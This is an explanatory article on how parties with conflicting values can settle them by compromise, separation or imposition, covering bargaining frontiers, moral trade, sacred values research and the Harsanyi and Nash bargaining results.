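# Settling conflicts of values by compromise, separation or imposition

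## What is a conflict of values, and what ways are there to settle it?

A conflict of values is a disagreement about what is worth having that would remain even if the parties agreed on every fact. It arises between agents (any person, group or machine that ranks outcomes and acts on the ranking) when they want different things from the same world. They can compromise on one shared outcome that gives each part of what it wants, they can separate by dividing the world and living apart, or one side can impose its values on the whole world. Most of the tools for comparing these settlements come from game theory, and others come from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's rankings into one decision. Political philosophers have long argued over which settlements people with deep moral differences could accept.

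### Values and facts

The usual distinction between the two kinds of disagreement comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, he distinguished disagreement in belief, where two people believe things that cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where they want things that cannot both happen. A couple who remember different months for their wedding anniversary disagree in belief, and their marriage certificate will settle it. John and his mother disagree in attitude, because she doesn't want him to play football given the dangers, and he wants to play anyway. More injury statistics won't settle their disagreement, since they already agree about the dangers.

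Most real disputes mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. In Stevenson's example of a wage negotiation, the union and the company may disagree about the cost of living and the company's earnings, and they may also want different wages. Some disputes that look moral are almost entirely factual. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, mentions two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently. We can find the conflict of values in a dispute by asking what the parties would still disagree about if they both knew everything relevant.

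Two people who disagree about a fact can both become better informed by pooling what they know, a remedy that conflicts of values lack. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, points out that facts are the same for everyone, so another person's belief is some evidence about what is true. Another person's wanting something is no evidence that I should want it too. Even in factual disputes, the remedy often fails in practice. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, observe that the factual claims in moral disputes often concern the distant past or the far future, where nobody can check them, and that the two sides may not trust the same sources. Such a disagreement can last as long as any conflict of values, and the parties may have to settle it by the same means.

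Some philosophers hold that moral convictions are beliefs, true or false. On that view, as Tersman (2022) explains, Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it, contradict each other just as they would over the age of the Earth. Others, including Stevenson, think that Jane and Eric have clashing attitudes. If moral truths exist and count as facts, a definition that requires people to be "agreed on every fact" might exclude every moral conflict, so it is useful only if "fact" means non-moral fact. Jane and Eric then have a conflict of values on either theory, and whoever decides what their canteen serves has the same problem.

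### The ecologists and the welfarists

Tomasik's main example involves two ideologies that between them control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if that means eliminating most wild habitats. In Tomasik's version, the two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner enforce its values everywhere, but any winner-takes-all contest would illustrate the same conflict. We can also suppose that both sides know exactly how much the animals suffer, so they disagree only about values.

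Each side gives every outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is by that side's values, where 0 is total loss and 100 is total victory. The numbers in between are defined by gambles, a method that Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. If the ecologists find some arrangement exactly as good as a 60% chance of total victory and a 40% chance of total loss, its utility to them is 60. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of one side's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe. Each side's utilities compare an arrangement only with that side's own best and worst outcomes, so two sides that both give it a 60 may not be equally happy with it.

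Now draw a graph, with the welfarists' utility along the bottom and the ecologists' up the side. Every arrangement that the two could bring about is a point on it. Total victory for the ecologists sits at the top left, at (0, 100), and total victory for the welfarists at the bottom right, at (100, 0). Many of the points between are wasteful, because some other arrangement would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. Throw those out and the outer edge remains. This is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. For illustration, Tomasik gives it a formula:

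ecologists' utility = 100 − (welfarists' utility)² / 100

The ecologists can have 96 points when the welfarists have 20, 75 when the welfarists have 50, and 36 when the welfarists have 80. The curve therefore bulges outward from the straight line between the two victories. The ecologists lose 4 points when the welfarists gain their first 20, and 36 when the welfarists gain their last 20. This is because the welfarists can start with the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and leave the big, majestic species until last. Nobody has measured this curve, and another pair of values would have a curve of a different shape.

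The disagreement point on the graph is what each party gets, or expects to get, if there is no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating what tariff it will charge on European imports if it joins the European Union. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country stays out. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing, and none has reason to accept less than disagreement would give it. In Tomasik's example, disagreement means fighting on for total control. If the two sides are equally matched, each has a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 0, which puts the disagreement point at (50, 50). That point is well inside the curve, and the two sides bargain over the space between the point and the curve.

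### Compromise, separation and imposition

Political theorists disagree about whether compromise is admirable, but rarely about what the word means. In *Against compromise in democracy?*, Baume and Papadopoulos find the same core in most definitions: the parties adjust to each other to settle a disagreement, and they consent to the terms. Each ends up supporting something it thinks worse than its first choice. To distinguish compromise from separation, the definition must also require a single shared outcome that gives each party part of what it wants. In Tomasik's example, both sides live with the same altered nature. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing those the ecologists value least, keep some of everything for diversity, and add lifelike robots and simulated animals that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good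 as complete victory.

Under separation, the parties divide resources or territory, and each party's values govern its own share. The ecologists would keep every predator and parasite on their continents, and the welfarists would remove them from theirs. This can ease a conflict without changing anybody's mind. Lyreskog and colleagues note that irreconcilable views cause trouble mainly when a common policy is needed, and much less when the people who hold them are separated by place or time. Federal states are a mild version. Baume and Papadopoulos cite Germany and Switzerland, which adapt how they carry out national laws to communities with different preferences. Forethought describes a much larger version, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want to maximize the sum of everyone's wellbeing, get all the other galaxies within reach.

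Imposition is a settlement in which one party's values govern everything. It can happen through conquest, but also through a vote. Forethought points out that a majority could ban things that a minority prizes but the majority has no particular use for. A lottery may be perfectly fair before the draw, but it also ends in imposition, because the loser then lives entirely under the winner's values.

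These definitions describe the arrangement people end up with, not how they reached it. Tomasik considers what rival factions might agree on before they spread through space. They could give each faction its own region, or they could design one compromise package and send it everywhere. Both options are bargains that need the factions' consent, so compromise and separation differ only in whether the parties share one arrangement or live under several. Separation can also happen without a bargain, when a victor draws the border. Imposition can also result from a bargain, since Nash allows for a fair bargain in which two parties agree to let chance decide which of them gains.

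### Bargaining parties and impartial processes

What each party can get from a bargain depends on its power. Suppose the ecologists are stronger and would win a fight 80% of the time. The disagreement point moves to 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. The ecologists will refuse anything below 80, which on Tomasik's frontier leaves the welfarists with at most about 45. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way around it. Even if a party gives every creature equal weight, the bargain still weights the parties by their power. The wild animals are not parties, so their interests count only as far as the welfarists can advance them in the bargain.

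Baume and Papadopoulos discuss both problems as objections to compromise in democracies: the weaker party may do badly because it is weaker, and the negotiators' consent doesn't protect people they don't represent. One of their examples is the Three-Fifths Compromise of 1787. The delegates who drafted the United States constitution agreed to count each slave in the Southern states as three-fifths of a person for representation and taxation, and the slaves had no delegates to represent them.

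Unlike a bargain, a value-aggregating process takes in the values of many agents and returns one decision or arrangement, and agents don't need power to be included. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, under which a machine would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Given the same two sets of scores, an impartial process might choose the point on the frontier where both sides score about 62. The ecologists, as the stronger side, would have rejected that point in a bargain. But the designer of such a process has to answer questions that are settled by default in a bargain by the parties' relative power, such as whose values count and how heavily. The designer also has to compare one party's score of 60 with another's, although the scales are arbitrary.

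An arbitrator stands somewhere between the two. Kıbrıs explains that a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what the parties will agree to, or as an arbitrator's advice about what they should agree to. If the parties are free to ignore the advice, a sensible arbitrator still has to offer each of them at least as much as they would get without an agreement. Forethought also distinguishes a procedure designed to give everyone what they want from one designed to pool everyone's best guesses about the right decision. These procedures can give very different results, and pooling guesses makes most sense if there is a right answer to guess at.

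### Would the parties agree after enough reflection?

If enough thought would lead the ecologists and the welfarists to want the same thing, their conflict would be temporary, and the best settlement might be the one that gave them time to think.

There are decent grounds for hoping that moral disagreement will shrink. Part of it comes from factual mistakes, or from errors of reasoning that people would admit if shown them. People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Opinion has moved a long way in one direction on slavery, civil rights and the position of women, and most governments that are not democracies now claim to be. Moral philosophy may also be too hard for human brains. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Much more capable reasoners,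 including future AI advisers, might settle questions that people have failed to answer for centuries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that these considerations have some force, but not enough. Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any aim, so people can agree on them and still disagree about what they are for. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure makes a life good, and someone who thinks that a good life is one in which a person's preferences are satisfied both want to cure diseases. But if each could completely redesign lives, the hedonist might head towards a uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, which the other would consider nearly worthless. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people have done very little moral reflection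 so far, so their views may be close now only because they haven't reflected enough to move far apart.

Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks. It may owe more to who won particular wars, the needs of industrial economies or the demands of trade than to better moral thinking, in which case it could stop or reverse when conditions change. Surveys don't show a general drift towards agreement either. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Of the 40 values they tracked, 27 diverged between countries. The spread of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people naming obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.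 However, neighbouring countries grew more alike over the same period, and the gaps on the most divergent values stopped widening in the later surveys. These results count against the idea that modernisation by itself brings values together, but because the surveys record everyday opinions, they are little evidence of what long and careful reflection would do.

The strongest argument that people could still disagree after reflection concerns what MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters, the many details that an ethical view has to fill in and that people may fill in differently even after reflecting. The argument assumes antirealism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Suppose two people reflect until both are classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best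 and which brains or machines produce them most efficiently. The range of possible experiences is enormous and mostly unknown, and if antirealism is true, nothing in the experiences themselves determines the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare hoping that shared human preferences will determine it to hoping that two people will pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against simplicity and how far people are willing to move from their present values.

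If moral realism is true, agreement is more likely. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or people might recognise the value of an experience by having it. Either way, very different minds could reach the same view. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this seriously enough to recommend acting much more on the assumption of broad convergence than on the assumption of almost none, mainly because they think good actions achieve more if convergence is broad. They find it less plausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, since shared human nature seems too weak to settle the details of their moral views. Even if realism is true, though, agreement in belief might not end the conflict. The truth could be strange and demanding, and people might avoid learning it, or learn it and carry on as before, as many people do who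 believe they ought to give more to charity.

The free-parameter argument makes exact agreement look unlikely if antirealism is true. How much that matters depends on how much people lose when their values differ slightly. Two utilitarians who each want to fill galaxies with the one best kind of experience could each lose nearly everything if they differ slightly over which kind that is. An ecologist who would be content with most of the large species and some of the rest loses much less from a small difference with a neighbour. Reflection could also shift some ecologists and some welfarists towards each other, if they found that they cared less about termites, or more about wolves, than they had supposed. But the arguments for convergence give neither side good reason to count on the other coming to agree completely.

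## When does compromise give each side more than a gamble on winning everything?

If the ecologists and the welfarists are equally strong, fighting for total control gives each side an expected 50 points. If they instead settle on the point of the frontier where the welfarists score 60, Tomasik's formula gives the ecologists 100 − 60²/100 = 64. The welfarists gain 10 points over the gamble and the ecologists gain 14, and neither side risks losing everything.

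The ecologists score more than 50 as long as the welfarists score less than about 71, so both sides do better than the gamble at any point on the frontier where the welfarists score between 50 and 71. Bargaining theorists have several rules for choosing among these points. Some pairs of opponents have no such points, depending on the shape of their frontier.

### Why the curve matters

Consider every possible gamble on total victory, from hopeless to certain. If the welfarists win with probability p, the gamble is worth 100p to them and 100(1 − p) to the ecologists. The two numbers always add up to 100, so on the graph the gambles form a straight line from one total victory to the other. The frontier bulges above this line. If the welfarists get a score of W, exactly what their gamble was worth, the ecologists gain

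(100 − W²/100) − (100 − W) = W − W²/100

At even odds, W is 50 and the gain from compromise is 25 points. The gain falls to 16 points at odds of 80 to 20, whichever side is favored, and to about 1 point when one side has a 99% chance of winning. On this curve, evenly matched opponents gain the most from settling. If the frontier were a straight line, giving the welfarists 60 points would leave 40 for the ecologists, who would do better to fight.

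This calculation leaves out the harm done by fighting. Tomasik imagines two equally matched bull seals contesting a harem of 100 cows. If they split the cows evenly, each gets as many as it would on average by fighting, and neither gets hurt. Opponents can avoid such losses by compromising even where the frontier is straight, though they often fight anyway. Where the frontier bulges outward, compromise gives them a further gain.

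### Where the bulge comes from

Part of the gain from compromise comes from each side securing what it cares about most and conceding what it cares about less. Suppose that the ecologists and the welfarists have to settle only the fate of the insects and the fate of the large animals. The welfarists put 60 of their 100 points on the insects, because there are so many of them, and 40 on the large animals. The ecologists put 30 points on the insects and 70 on the large animals. If the welfarists decide what happens to the insects and the ecologists decide what happens to the large animals, the welfarists score 60 and the ecologists score 70.

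With hundreds of such issues, and each side first making the concessions that lose it least, the possible compromises would form a smooth curve like the frontier. Tomasik describes a law that works this way. A company trains robots by a very effective method that makes them suffer, and legislators let it keep using the method only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the uses that matter most to it, and the robots suffer much less.

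Opponents may also need different resources. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants to run simulations of flourishing lives. The paperclip makers need planets with iron and carbon, and the simulators need stars for energy. If neither faction minds risk, each values an even chance of winning everything the same as half of every planet and half of every star. But suppose the paperclip makers get 80% of their value from planets and the simulators get 80% of theirs from stars. If the paperclip makers take all the planets and the simulators take all the stars, each gets 80% of the value of winning everything instead of 50%. Forethought notes that people could also trade if some want rocky planets to live on and others want to preserve beautiful regions of space, or if some want their share soon and others are happy to wait.

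One side's dislike of risk is enough to make compromise better for both sides than a gamble. Suppose a cautious faction values its share of the world at ten times the square root of the percentage it holds, while its opponent values each percent at one point. An even chance of having everything is worth 50 points to each. If the cautious faction takes a third of the world and its opponent takes two-thirds, they score about 58 and 67. Insurance works in the same way, because a householder will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk that hardly matters to the insurer. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. Her chance of winning the whole future is tiny, but a minute share of it would give her nearly everything she wants. Each side's points already reflect its attitude to gambles, so the bulge in the frontier includes this gain, and adding it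 separately would count it twice.

The last source is a hybrid good, which serves two sets of values with the same resources. In Forethought's example, some people care only about bliss and others care mainly about wisdom. If they split the world's resources, each group gets half of what it wants. They might instead create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If each group thought this 90% as good as a world of its own design, both would get 90 points.

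Whether a hybrid works depends on how exacting people are. Lifelike robot animals might satisfy some ecologists, but Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would have been less satisfied with "robot beasties". Dennett was glad to know there were predators in his woods even when he didn't see them. The welfarists might have doubts too, since the robots would probably need to suffer a little to function well.

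### Moral trade

Two people can gain from their moral differences even in everyday decisions. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities. He thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as Paul gives up meat. Paul thinks the small sacrifice is well worth several hundred dollars a year for the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

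This is a moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different moral views each do something the other values more, so that both think the world is better for it. It can work even between people who disagree completely about an issue, if they agree about something else. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a gun control charity. Because the donations would roughly cancel out and both people think well of Oxfam, they send it the $2,000 instead.

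Both can gain from the trade even if they don't agree that the donations would exactly cancel out. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Then each thinks the two donations together do as much for their cause as an unopposed donation of $500. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaigners.

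People have made some trades of this kind. Before the US presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in swing states with supporters of Al Gore in safe states to swap votes. Gore got votes where they might decide the result, and Nader kept his share of the national total. In an international example from Pelc's early draft *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the environmental organisation Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987, and Bolivia established protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. A 2012 website called Repledge was meant to arrange trades like Rebecca and Christopher's, but for donations to American parties instead of guns. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of unanswered questions about election law.

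Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, and he separates two problems. One is a lack of factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is doing its part. A customer and a greengrocer need little of it because they exchange money and vegetables on the spot, but Paul's diet lasts for years and Victoria can't see most of it. As in ordinary business, Paul and Victoria can check on each other and end the deal if either has lapsed, or they can each deposit money that they would forfeit by cheating.

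Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian, Victoria is giving something up for a change that would have happened without the deal. She can't check this, and a contract doesn't help, because even Paul may not know what he would have been eating in five years' time. He also has a reason not to tell her if he is starting to lose his taste for meat. Ord advises keeping the deals short, perhaps a year, and making them with friends or people known to be honest. Ordinary trade rarely has this problem, because sellers don't usually give their goods away.

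### Where the gain disappears

Tomasik also describes two agents who have nothing to gain from compromise. One wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both need the same metal. Each values its product in proportion to the quantity, and no object counts as both a paperclip and a staple. The paperclip maker is twice as powerful, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning all the metal. That chance is worth as much to it as a guaranteed two-thirds of the metal, and the staple maker is likewise indifferent between a one-third chance and a guaranteed third. Because the frontier is a straight line, neither agent has any reason to prefer the split unless fighting itself causes losses.

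This result requires the values to be both linear in resources and mutually exclusive. If the staple maker discovered a staple that could hold a paperclip inside it, the two would have a hybrid good to bargain over.

For some agents, compromise is worse than the gamble. An agent might believe, for example, that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. To this agent, an even chance of getting all the matter within reach, M, is worth M²/2, or 50 points if getting all of it is worth 100. A guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², which is M²/4, or only 25 points. If both sides have values like this, the frontier of possible compromises lies below the straight line between one side winning everything and the other doing so, and both prefer the gamble. They could still agree to draw lots instead of fighting, but the result would be imposition because the winner would take everything.

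Tomasik thinks that such agents are rare. Even they can make a deal with a sufficiently cautious opponent. If the cautious faction described earlier takes 28% of the matter and leaves 72% to the agent who wants an enormous brain, they score about 53 and 52 respectively, slightly more than each would expect from the gamble.

Forethought expects little gain from trade when both sides have values that are linear in resources and care equally about every time and place. A hybrid good is still possible, but if each side's best use of matter is very specific, any mixture is likely to be poor by both standards. People with similar views can therefore have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. Annie and Bob both think that worship matters most, but they worship different gods and neither sees any value in worshipping both at once, so they compete over the same part of life. Claudia cares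 mainly about the environment. Annie can do more for the environment and Claudia can support Annie's worship, with each giving up little of what she values.

Political polarisation can have a similar effect. In one of Pelc's examples, a vegetarian gives up proprietary software for a year, and an open-source campaigner gives up meat in return. This works because each is almost indifferent to the other's cause. When people's opinions on every subject line up with their party, it is harder to find two people who care strongly about different things.

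### Why people refuse compromises that would benefit them

Even bitter enemies may have compromises that both would prefer to the status quo. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) looked for such compromises between Israelis and Palestinians. In the spring of 2022 they interviewed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis about peace deals covering eight issues, including settlements, water, prisoners and the status of Jerusalem. A deal could either change or keep the current arrangement on each issue, so there were 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of them and then placed the status quo in the ranking. From these rankings the researchers estimated how much the average member of each group valued each change, and they found 55 deals that both groups preferred to the status quo.

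One of the best deals for both sides combined Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people with free movement, open access to holy sites and a mutual release of prisoners. It left settlement building and the control of Jerusalem as they were. These are averages, though, and a quarter of the Israelis ranked the status quo above every deal they saw. For Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, less than a third as many deals were acceptable as for other Israelis. The interviews took place before the attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and attitudes may have changed since. Cavatorta and colleagues also assumed that people will trade one issue off against another, which many people say they won't do.

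Some refusals to compromise have ordinary explanations. Tomasik asks why charities on opposite sides of the abortion or gun debate don't agree to give up spending that cancels out, as Rebecca and Christopher did. Each charity may be overconfident about its own effectiveness, or its work may not be purely political. Planned Parenthood, for example, is an American organisation that supports abortion rights but also provides health services. Political donors may also want to show which side they are on, which they can't do by giving to Oxfam.

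A deeper kind of refusal involves sacred values, which a community regards as infinitely important, so that it considers even comparing them with ordinary goods wrong. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) first asked 127 students from political groups about things that money might buy. Some were routine, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and others were taboo, such as votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, showed hardly any outrage at either, so what counts as sacred varies between groups.

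In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In some versions, the director could instead spend the $1,000,000 cost of the transplant on equipment and doctors' salaries. Tetlock and colleagues call this a taboo trade-off because it weighs a life against money. In other versions, he had one liver for two dying boys, a tragic trade-off between two lives. Readers of the tragic versions were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). Readers of the taboo versions were more outraged if he thought for a long time (4.48) than if he decided quickly (3.23), even when he chose to save Johnny.

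This reaction makes negotiators' work harder, because they need to deliberate at length. If the public thinks a holy city is beyond price, it may resent its own negotiators for finding out what the other side would offer for it. However, Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with taboo trade-offs when someone presents them as routine or tragic.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested the idea on people involved in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed the compromises in question, and some were absolutists, who would reject any trade over the issue however much their people might benefit. Among them were the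 46% of settlers who would never give up part of the Land of Israel and the 54% of students who held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return sacred.

Each participant considered one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the settler experiments, the basic deal had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third had no payment, but the Palestinians would give up any claim to the right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession required nothing more of Israel and brought it no material benefit, since Israel would not have had to absorb any refugees under the basic deal either.

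The added benefits reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. The effect was not limited to cash, since some of the deals offered a life of peace and prosperity instead. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust and cutting intense support for violence among settlers to about a quarter. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so confidence can't explain the change.

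The deals were hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real treaty. Money also doesn't always backfire in national conflicts. Cavatorta and colleagues cite research in Cyprus in which financial compensation increased support for an agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of later work on sacred values, repeats the warning against buying off the most committed fighters, but acknowledges that weighing costs and benefits may also play a large part in such conflicts.

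The framework of gambles and frontiers can accommodate part of this. Someone who gives up land for peace may think the deal is worse if they also take a billion dollars, because then they have sold the land. The two deals are then different outcomes, and the one with the money scores lower. An absolutist who would score almost any partial deal near 0 is like the agent who wants one enormous brain, and should prefer even a poor chance of total victory to most of the land. But the absolutists in these experiments softened without getting any more land, which suggests that many of them objected to the kind of exchange as well as to the loss.

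### Compromise and integrity

Philosophers have long claimed that principles are harder to compromise on than interests. If a union asks for a 6% rise and gets 4%, it has most of what it wanted. But someone who thinks abortion is murder, and who supports a law that prevents two-thirds of abortions, has also, in their own view, supported a law that permits murder. They may feel they have lost their integrity by taking part in something they condemn. Tetlock and colleagues draw on a related idea, which they trace to the philosopher Joseph Raz, that some commitments partly consist in refusing to make certain comparisons. For example, someone who works out how much money a friendship is worth has already stopped being a proper friend.

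One reply is that refusing to compromise also has a moral downside. If the welfarists reject the 60-point deal because it leaves some wild animals suffering, they protect their own integrity but accept an even chance that all of those animals will go on suffering.

Many principles also allow deals. A side constraint is a rule that a person must not break even to bring about something better, so it excludes only the deals that require that person to break it. Neither Victoria nor Paul does anything they think is wrong. Ord adds that someone who refuses to inflict suffering on animals presumably cares at least a little whether other people inflict it. Followers of Aristotle, who held that we become just by doing just things, might hope that a few years without meat would make Paul more compassionate. Strict principles can even make trade easier, because a person who would never break a promise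 is a safer partner than one who would cheat whenever the results looked better.

The reply is weaker where a compromise would make people do things they think wrong. A rule against causing suffering may allow the welfarists to agree to stop opposing the ecologists' nature reserves, but it probably won't allow them to agree to help breed the predators. Tomasik also warns that people who adopt a compromise for strategic reasons may gradually come to think of it as the right policy in itself, and forget that they once wanted something better.

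Pelc's survey experiments, on about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election, suggest that most people don't object to moral trade as such. Majorities were open to deals in which political opponents redirect their donations to a neutral cause, although support was lower for deals about reproductive rights than for deals about party politics. People with stronger views were less willing, and people who judge actions by their consequences were more willing than people who judge them by duties. The most common worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort at treating beliefs as something to trade. But these deals were easy to accept on principle, because giving money to a neutral cause such as an animal shelter violates hardly anyone's convictions.

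## Which of the possible compromises should be chosen?

If the ecologists would win a fight 80% of the time, both sides prefer any deal on Tomasik's frontier that gives the welfarists between 20 and about 44.7 points to fighting. At the lower end, the ecologists score 96 and get the whole gain from compromise. At the upper end, the welfarists get it. Within this range, a better deal for one side is worse for the other, and they can't choose between the deals just by wanting to avoid a fight. Tomasik notes that any deal in the range could be stable. If the ecologists are certain to insist on 90 points, the welfarists can do no better than accept, and the same is true for the ecologists if the welfarists are certain to insist on 40.

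The two sides could divide the world in proportion to their chances of winning a fight. But this is only one of many deals that would be better for both than fighting, as *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, points out. If both would lose enough by fighting, each can truthfully claim that even a deal giving it everything would leave both better off than a fight.

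The everyday answer is to split the difference. Räikkä (2024), in *Compromises and Fairness*, imagines two colleagues who find eight bottles of champagne. The boss, a champagne expert, sincerely thinks she should have all eight because she would enjoy them most. Her junior thinks they should have four each, which we can suppose is fair. A passer-by suggests six for the boss and two for the junior, halfway between their demands. Räikkä partly defends this split, since the boss's view isn't absurd, but the junior loses two bottles by starting with a reasonable demand. Bargaining theorists mostly ignore demands and start from the parties' utilities and what each would get without a deal.

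### Weighted sums

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that narrows the question. He assumed that each member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, as the ecologists and welfarists do, and that the group itself (or whoever chooses for it) does the same. Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Finally, the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, and prefers one whenever all its members do. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

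group's utility = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first member's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on. If two arrangements have the same utility for every member, the group must be indifferent between them, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two arrangements gives each member a utility halfway between that member's utilities for the two. Since the group also follows expected utility, its utility for the coin toss must be halfway as well. Only a weighted sum behaves like this for every pair of arrangements and at all odds, apart from an added constant, which makes no difference to any choice.

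The economist Peter Diamond disputed the assumption that a group should rank gambles as a person does. If a parent has one toy and two equally deserving children, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the toy to one of them. But a parent who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions and is indifferent about which child gets the toy must think the coin toss is no better than giving it to either child directly.

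Even people who agree with Diamond will find weights hard to avoid if they want an efficient compromise. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum, as long as the parties can draw lots between plans. Drawing lots fills in any inward dent in the frontier, so at any point on it we can lay a ruler against the curve with every possible arrangement on one side. The slope of the ruler gives the weights. On Tomasik's frontier, when the welfarists have W points, one more point for them costs the ecologists W/50 points. At W = 25 the cost is half a point, so somebody who counts the ecologists' points twice as heavily as the welfarists' has no reason to move in either direction. In general, choosing a point on this frontier amounts to giving the welfarists a share of the weight equal to

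W / (W + 50)

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, but he argued separately for equal weights, based on not knowing who one will turn out to be.

Weights are less helpful where the frontier is straight, because a weighted sum picks out a middle point only where the frontier curves. Tomasik considers adding up the factions' values in proportion to their power. If the paperclip maker has twice the staple maker's power, he takes the result to be a split of two-thirds to one-third. But a machine that maximised twice the number of paperclips plus the number of staples would make only paperclips, because each bit of metal adds more to the total as paperclips. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all the ways of dividing the metal.

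### Three rules for dividing the gain

John Nash's rule is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. In the running example, that means choosing the point on the frontier with the largest value of

(welfarists' score − 20) × (ecologists' score − 80)

Substituting the formula for the frontier turns this into (W − 20)(20 − W²/100), which is largest where 3W² − 40W − 2000 = 0, at W = 33.3. The ecologists then score 88.9. (Tomasik, working from a table of trial values, puts the answer near 34 and 88.)

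A product of utilities has no obvious meaning, and Nash didn't begin with one. He began with four conditions on a reasonable rule, which Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, sets out:

- Efficiency: no other deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
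- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule wasn't going to pick doesn't change its choice.

We can see how these conditions lead to the product by laying the ruler against the frontier at Nash's point, where the welfarists gain 13.3 and the ecologists 8.9. One end of the ruler marks a gain of 26.7 for the welfarists and nothing for the ecologists, and the other a gain of 17.8 for the ecologists and nothing for the welfarists. Nash's point is exactly halfway between the ends. If every deal up to the ruler were possible, we could rescale the two sides' gains to make their positions interchangeable, and efficiency and symmetry would require the midpoint. Fewer deals are actually possible, but the midpoint is one of them, so by the independence condition it is still the answer.

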